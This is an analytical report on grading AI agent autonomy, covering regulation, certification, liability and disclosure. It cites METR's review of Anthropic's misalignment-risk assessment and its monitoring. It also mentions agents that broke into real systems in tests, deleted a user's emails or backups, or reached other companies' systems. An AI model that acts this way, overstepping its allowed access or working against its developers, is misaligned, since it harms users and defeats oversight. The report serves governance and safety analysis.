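Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this reasoning for METR, which independently evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher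 risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Their reason for calling the risk low could stop applying without any change in how Anthropic deploys its models. It is also hard to tell how limited a model is. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks in a preliminary evaluation. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions and made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully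 and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what it could do.

Capabilities have also been rising quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

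If the developer replaces the model in set-up 4 with a much more capable one, none of the grades used for the date repair would change, because the model still plans freely and works on the same live system with the same key. The risk, however, could rise or fall. Suppose the new model makes half as many harmful mistakes, but 30% of those get past the automated check instead of 11%. The number of uncaught harmful actions would rise from 40 to about 55 a year.

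Zheng and colleagues do record capability, but they use it for nearly the opposite purpose. In their procedure, a more capable system may qualify for more autonomy, which makes sense when the main danger is that the system will do its job badly. Jurkovic and colleagues were considering models that might work against their developers, where a lack of skill is a protection. An organisation that moved an agent from C4 to C5 could consider giving it A5 autonomy just as it was losing that protection. Its reviewers would notice only if their risk questionnaire included a question about what the new model could do that the old one couldn't. The organisation should therefore record the model's version beside the grades and repeat the estimate whenever the model changes.

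## Classifications in standards, law and public disclosure

A company that grades only its own agents can use any scale, but regulators, courts and customers need grades that mean the same thing across companies. Official bodies have only begun to provide such grades.

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that covers agents along with other AI systems. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In the United States, NIST aims to produce voluntary guidelines through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026) suggests six levels of autonomy to members of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that Reavis co-founded and runs.

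| | Status | Grades plans? | Grades the environment? | Grades human involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | No | No | No, but oversight of high-risk systems has to suit their autonomy |
| IMDA | Guidance | Roughly: a fixed procedure or the agent's own judgement | Roughly: sandbox, internal systems or external systems | Yes, in four degrees |
| NIST | Voluntary guidelines in preparation | No | No | No |
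| Reavis | Proposal for discussion | Only at level 2, where people approve a plan | Only at level 3, where people set boundaries | Yes, in six levels |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's *AI Act*, which the European Commission's page describes as the first legal framework on AI anywhere, defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". An introductory passage explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, but the Act doesn't specify how many levels there are or how to tell them apart. The definition therefore covers set-ups 3 and 4 of the date repair equally. The same passage excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so the Act probably doesn't cover the script in set-up 2, even though that script can send a faulty program to every customer.

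The Act instead grades uses and the capability of general-purpose models. Some uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, count as high-risk and bring stricter duties. General-purpose models count as a "systemic risk" if they are capable enough, which regulators estimate partly from the computing power used to train them. In *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, a policy brief from the think tank Interface, Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025) object that capability alone doesn't show how people use a system or how much control they keep. They add that a list of uses works less well for a general-purpose system, which can move between uses with very different risks. An agent that screens job applications is generally high-risk under the Act, while the agent in set-up 4 probably isn't.

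Under the EU AI Act, oversight measures for a high-risk system must suit its risks, level of autonomy and context. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk. Neither provision includes a scale, so a developer and a regulator could agree that an agent is highly autonomous and still disagree about how much oversight it needs.

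There is a reasonable case for leaving the levels undefined, because legislators finished the Act in 2024, before most of today's agents existed, and a scale written then might have fitted them badly. But without defined levels, companies can't tell in advance how the Act applies to them, and regulators have to judge each case. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission would gain powers on 2 August 2026 to demand access to frontier models, and that its evaluation unit had 36 staff.

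The EU maintains that its existing rules are sufficient. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts began to question how far the EU's powers under those rules reach after agents from several companies broke into real systems during tests. A grade attached to a finished product wouldn't have covered these break-ins, because they happened in testing.

Two groups that advise the Commission, one on science and one on ethics, published a joint statement on 16 November 2026. According to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), they want stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Reversibility would be a useful addition, since neither a list of uses nor a measure of capability captures it. The statement is advisory and doesn't change any company's duties.

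### Singapore's framework

IMDA's framework comes closest to pairing predictability with scope. The current version, 1.5, dates from May 2026 and incorporates comments from more than 60 companies. It distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide how to pursue a goal. IMDA illustrates the distinction with four versions of a software engineering agent.

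| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Lists folders but needs approval to read a file, and can't write files or use the web | Uses the web and changes files, but with approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file, but can't change files or access external systems | Uses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result by itself |

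The agent in set-up 4 clearly belongs in the bottom right cell. The top right cell is less satisfactory, because IMDA's notion of autonomy combines who chooses the steps with how often a person approves them. That cell would hold both the script in set-up 2, which follows a fixed procedure without supervision, and an agent that plans freely but stops for approval before every command. The two need different safeguards, since the script needs a single check of its settings file and the agent needs a reviewer who stays attentive through dozens of prompts.

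Action-space also covers what people have allowed an agent to do, which can be much less than its reachable set. An agent allowed to edit a repository and start a build may have a modest action-space on paper but still be able to change the live system. IMDA recommends tracing how untrusted data could move through a system, which would reveal some indirect routes like this one.

The framework's first step is to limit agents before anyone deploys them. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes these limits as applying to agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, is more specific. It recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access, and advises against installing the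 software on a main work computer that holds sensitive data. Approval steps should be built into the system where possible, because an agent may "forget" an instruction in its prompt. Before launch, testers should attempt forbidden actions to check that the restrictions hold.

IMDA lists five factors that affect how bad a failure would be, including reversibility and access to sensitive data, and five that affect how likely one is, including autonomy and the complexity of the task. Access to external systems is on both lists because an agent with it can leak data or overload someone else's service, and is also more exposed to attackers' instructions. IMDA gives no scores or cut-offs for the factors, so an organisation has to turn them into grades itself.

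Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, did this for its internal IT request agent. It scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into a tier where the agent acts once the user confirms its proposal, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include deployments to live systems.

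This approach grades tasks instead of the agent, so the same agent can have a lot of freedom with passwords and none with deployments. Dayos puts requests for access in the lowest tier, which it considers fully reversible, but this looks doubtful because giving an employee access to a folder is a change to permissions, and those are in the highest tier. The company can withdraw the access later, but the employee may already have copied the files, and two weeks could pass before an audit. The person who confirms the agent's proposal is presumably the one who asked for access. IMDA's account of the case includes the money Dayos saved but no error rate, so it doesn't show how well the tiers work.

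### NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance

NIST's 2026 initiative on AI agents, led by its center CAISI, has no levels, unlike its earlier scheme for unmanned vehicles. NIST lists three aims: voluntary guidelines to inform standards that industry will write, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and on how agents prove their identity. Early in 2026, NIST asked for public comments on agent security and on a paper about identity and authorization.

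This work could still narrow an agent's scope. In set-up 4, the live system receives a valid key but can't detect whether the developer or the agent is using it. If agents had their own identities, the live system could let the developer deploy a program and let the agent only propose one, without anyone first having to grade the agent's autonomy.

The Cloud Security Alliance's levels are much closer to a traditional ladder. Reavis modelled them on the levels for self-driving cars:

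- level 0: the AI informs people, who take every action;
- level 1: a person approves each action before the AI carries it out;
- level 2: a person approves a plan or a batch of actions;
- level 3: the AI acts freely within set boundaries and asks when it reaches one;
- level 4: the AI acts across a broad scope while people watch for problems;
- level 5: the AI can set its own goals.

Levels 1 and 2 depend on when a person approves something, while level 3 depends on where the boundaries are. One level 3 agent might therefore edit settings on a test machine, while another might spend up to $1,000 at a time from a company account. Reavis recognises that autonomy alone doesn't determine risk, and suggests a table matching each combination of level and capability with suitable controls. For example, someone would approve every payment at level 1, while at level 3 the company would cap amounts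 and restrict payees.

The level would also determine who can authorise a deployment and how often to review it. The manager responsible for the work could approve a level 1 agent and review it after a year. A level 4 agent would need an executive's signature and perhaps a weekly review. Reavis thinks no company should deploy level 5 agents today.

Reavis also insists that boundaries be "technically enforced, not just policy-documented". If the developer in set-up 4 tells the agent to stay away from the live system but leaves the key on the machine, the agent would be at level 3 according to the instruction, but Reavis would put it at level 4 because of what it can do. Reavis leaves open how an auditor could verify an agent's level, whether one agent can have several levels, and whether three levels would do as well as six. Reavis published the scheme in January 2026 to invite discussion,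 so a company that claims to meet it isn't claiming to meet a standard.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Suppose a customer loses money because the agent in set-up 4 deployed a program that misreads dates. To win compensation for negligence, the customer normally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Soder and colleagues explain that this is difficult because different companies may have built the model, the harness and the tools, and a user set up the agent. If the agent chose a step that nobody foresaw, it is hard to show that more care by any of them would have prevented the loss.

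One proposal is to borrow from British law on self-driving cars. Under a 2018 act, an insurer compensates the victim of a crash and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under a 2024 act, the company that obtained authorisation for the self-driving system, rather than the person in the driver's seat, is criminally responsible for how the car drives itself. The person remains responsible for other duties, such as making sure passengers wear seat belts.

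Soder and colleagues apply this idea to five levels of agent autonomy. The levels combine how general an agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how open its environment is. At low levels, a user who directs a narrow tool would bear most of the liability. At level 5, more would fall on developers, because users can do little to control the agent. The brief is inconsistent about where liability shifts. Its summary describes levels 3 and 4 as a transition towards developers, but the main text leaves liability at level 3 with users and places the shift between levels 3 and 4.

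The level might also determine which kind of liability applies. Under strict liability, a party pays even if it took every reasonable precaution, and the law usually reserves this for dangerous activities. Soder and colleagues think strict liability is unlikely to suit levels 1 to 3. They consider it possible at level 5, and at level 4 if checks such as approving plans and limiting web access don't reduce the danger enough.

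The main reason to make liability follow control is that it puts pressure on whoever can prevent the harm. If developers carried more liability for level 5 agents, they would have a reason to sell level 3 or 4 agents with working approval steps instead.

But a user can also give up control on purpose. A developer who is tired of permission prompts, for example, might turn them off. That raises the agent's level and, on a simple reading of the rule, reduces the user's liability. Soder and colleagues recognize this danger and argue that neither side should be "fully off the hook". Users would still owe care in choosing an agent and deciding where to use it.

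With that correction, much depends on whether "control" means control during the run or before it. The user in set-up 4 has almost none during the run but made the most important decision beforehand by leaving a live key where the agent could use it. The agent's developer may not have known the key existed. It seems fairer to ask who made each choice. The user could be responsible for supplying the key, and the developer for an agent that deletes backups while repairing a date. In the PocketOS case, the hosting company might be responsible for a token that could do more than its customer realised. Levels would then help a court decide how much care to expect from each party, which is the main role Soder and colleagues want for them, but they wouldn't determine who is to blame.

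The British precedent also has weaknesses. When Soder and colleagues wrote in April 2025, no such cars were in use on British roads, so there was little evidence of how well the law works. The law also depends on the state authorising each type of car before use, and no government body does that for agents. The insurance rule may be the easiest part to copy. Compulsory insurance would let a customer with a faulty program receive compensation without first knowing what level an agent was running at, which the customer has no way to find out.

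### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify an agent's level of autonomy in advance. Their scale has five levels, each defined by the user's role. An autonomy certificate would give the highest level at which the agent may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. The certificate would be attached to the agent's other data so that developers and other agents could read it.

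The certifier could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The agent's developer would give it a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The certifier would then run its own private tests. It would issue the certificate if the results matched the case; otherwise, the developer would have to change the agent or the argument.

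A change to the agent's specifications or environment could void the certificate. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval, and nobody has tested whether it does. The developer would then repeat the procedure, though a small change could get a quicker review.

It is hard to prove that an agent never exceeds its level. Suppose an agent is meant to ask for approval before every deployment but fails to ask once in 1,000 runs. A certifier that tested it 300 times would have about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. A developer has a much stronger case if the harness blocks every deployment that a person hasn't approved, instead of relying on the model to decide when to ask, because the certifier can inspect the harness's code and try to get around it.

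The assisted evaluations that Feng and colleagues suggest don't quite suit certification. They measure the least help an agent needs to succeed, but a certificate has to show the most an agent will do without help. An agent that could finish every task alone, but whose harness makes it stop for approval, would count as level 5 if the testers switched the approvals off.

The certificate would record the environment without grading it. An agent that works in an offline container and one that works on a live payment system could both hold a level 4 certificate. A buyer would therefore have to read the entry on the environment as well as the level, and check that it matched their own environment.

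Feng and colleagues think certificates would help people combine agents from different developers. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions that never came, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer the group. Certificates need less strict proof for this purpose than for safety, since a wrong label would mostly waste time.

### What developers disclose about 30 agents

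Certifiers would get private access to an agent, but most buyers and regulators have to rely on what its developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, shows that developers often publish little. Researchers used language models to find 95 candidates, then selected 30 that the public could use by the end of 2025. Each agent had to work with limited supervision, pursue complex goals, change things through tools and handle varied tasks. It also had to attract wide interest or come from a major developer.

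Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all. Each researcher covered the same fields for every agent, so that one person judged each question consistently, and at least one other researcher checked every entry. They used only public information and didn't run their own tests. They gave the companies four weeks to make corrections and received substantive comments on four agents.

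| Type of agent | Number | Usual level on Feng and colleagues' scale | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1 to 3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 4 to 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 1 to 2 while people design them, 3 to 5 in use | 69 of 104 (66%) |

These ranges describe whole categories, and a single product can fall outside them. ChatGPT Agent, which the Index counts as a chat agent, operates at levels 2 to 4, depending on the task. Users of such products may not expect an ordinary-looking request to start a series of actions on the web.

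The autonomy level of enterprise agents changes most between design and use. An employee designs an agent by choosing its triggers, actions and limits, and the finished agent may then start whenever an email arrives or a record changes. HubSpot's agents run at levels 1 to 3 during design and at level 5 once such a trigger is on, so assessing them only during design would greatly underestimate their autonomy in use.

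The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight of its fields. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than its underlying model. An evaluation of the model alone can't show what the agent will do with a particular set of tools.

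The Index found documented sandboxing or virtual machines for only nine of the 30 agents, mostly developer tools and browser agents. Documentation for seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described optional guardrails but no sandboxing. The 21 agents without documented sandboxing or virtual machines may still be sandboxed, because the Index distinguishes "none found" from confirmed absence. But a buyer who needs to know an agent's scope can't assume that they are.

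The Index describes HubSpot's focus on a company's internal databases as a "natural sandbox", since it limits effects on outsiders. It isn't a sandbox as earlier sections define the term, because the agent can change live customer records that the company depends on.

Some of the high levels also result from the researchers' decision to include only agents at level 2 or above, so the Index can't show what share of all AI products is highly autonomous. It covers five browser agents, too few to support broad conclusions about browser agents in general. Its evidence on disclosure is stronger, because these are popular products from well-known companies, which should find it easier than most to publish safety information.

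### Keeping a label accurate

Users can change an agent after someone has graded it, which is a problem for any public label. Claude Code's manual mode, for example, asks before running most commands, but many users have created rules that let some commands run without asking. HubSpot's agents require approval by default, but a business can remove that requirement. The Index therefore grades the most capable version that a customer could easily set up. This is sensible for a buyer's guide, but the label doesn't distinguish companies that keep approval requirements from those that remove them.

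The natural approach is to grade the configuration in use. The developer could publish the highest level the product allows, and each organisation could record the level at which it runs the agent. An outsider would still have to trust the organisation's record or ask for evidence, such as an export of the settings. Liability could give organisations a reason to keep accurate records if courts treated a missing record as a lack of care.

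Developers may also design agents to stay just below a threshold. If level 5 brings strict liability and level 4 might not, a developer can add one approval button and call the result level 4. Soder and colleagues would welcome the button if it gave users real control. But most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. A button that people nearly always press would shift liability towards users without making anyone much safer.

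A certifier could test whether the approval step works by slipping harmful actions into a trial, as Anthropic did, and grant the lower level only if users refuse enough of them. IMDA recommends that organisations audit human oversight regularly and monitor how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond; a reviewer who approves everything within two seconds probably isn't reading the requests. A developer could, however, raise the override rate by having the agent propose obviously bad actions.

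An agent's model can change while its label stays the same. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose among models from different providers, and HubSpot's platform selects a model automatically. Nearly all the agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so one new release could make many labels out of date at once. However, a certifier could test a new model once and share the results across all the agents that use it, though it would still have to test each agent's own tools and limits.

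Feng and colleagues propose renewing the certificate after each change, but this could require many reviews. A company with 200 agents, each getting a new model four times a year and a new tool or setting every month, would need 3,200 reviews a year. A quicker review for small changes would help, but it would require a reliable way to tell which changes are small. IMDA warns that minor changes can have an outsized impact as systems become more complex, and in Irregular's tests, one open network connection gave agents access to other companies' systems.

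Sorting changes by whether they narrow or widen an agent's scope may work better. Removing a tool or closing a connection rarely widens it, so those changes could wait for the next scheduled review. A new tool, credential or model, or a wider network rule, would require a fresh grade before the agent runs again. The harness could enforce part of this by comparing the current settings with the certified ones at the start of each run and withholding the live key if they differ. This check wouldn't detect a forgotten token in an attached folder, so a person would still have to search the environment from time to time.
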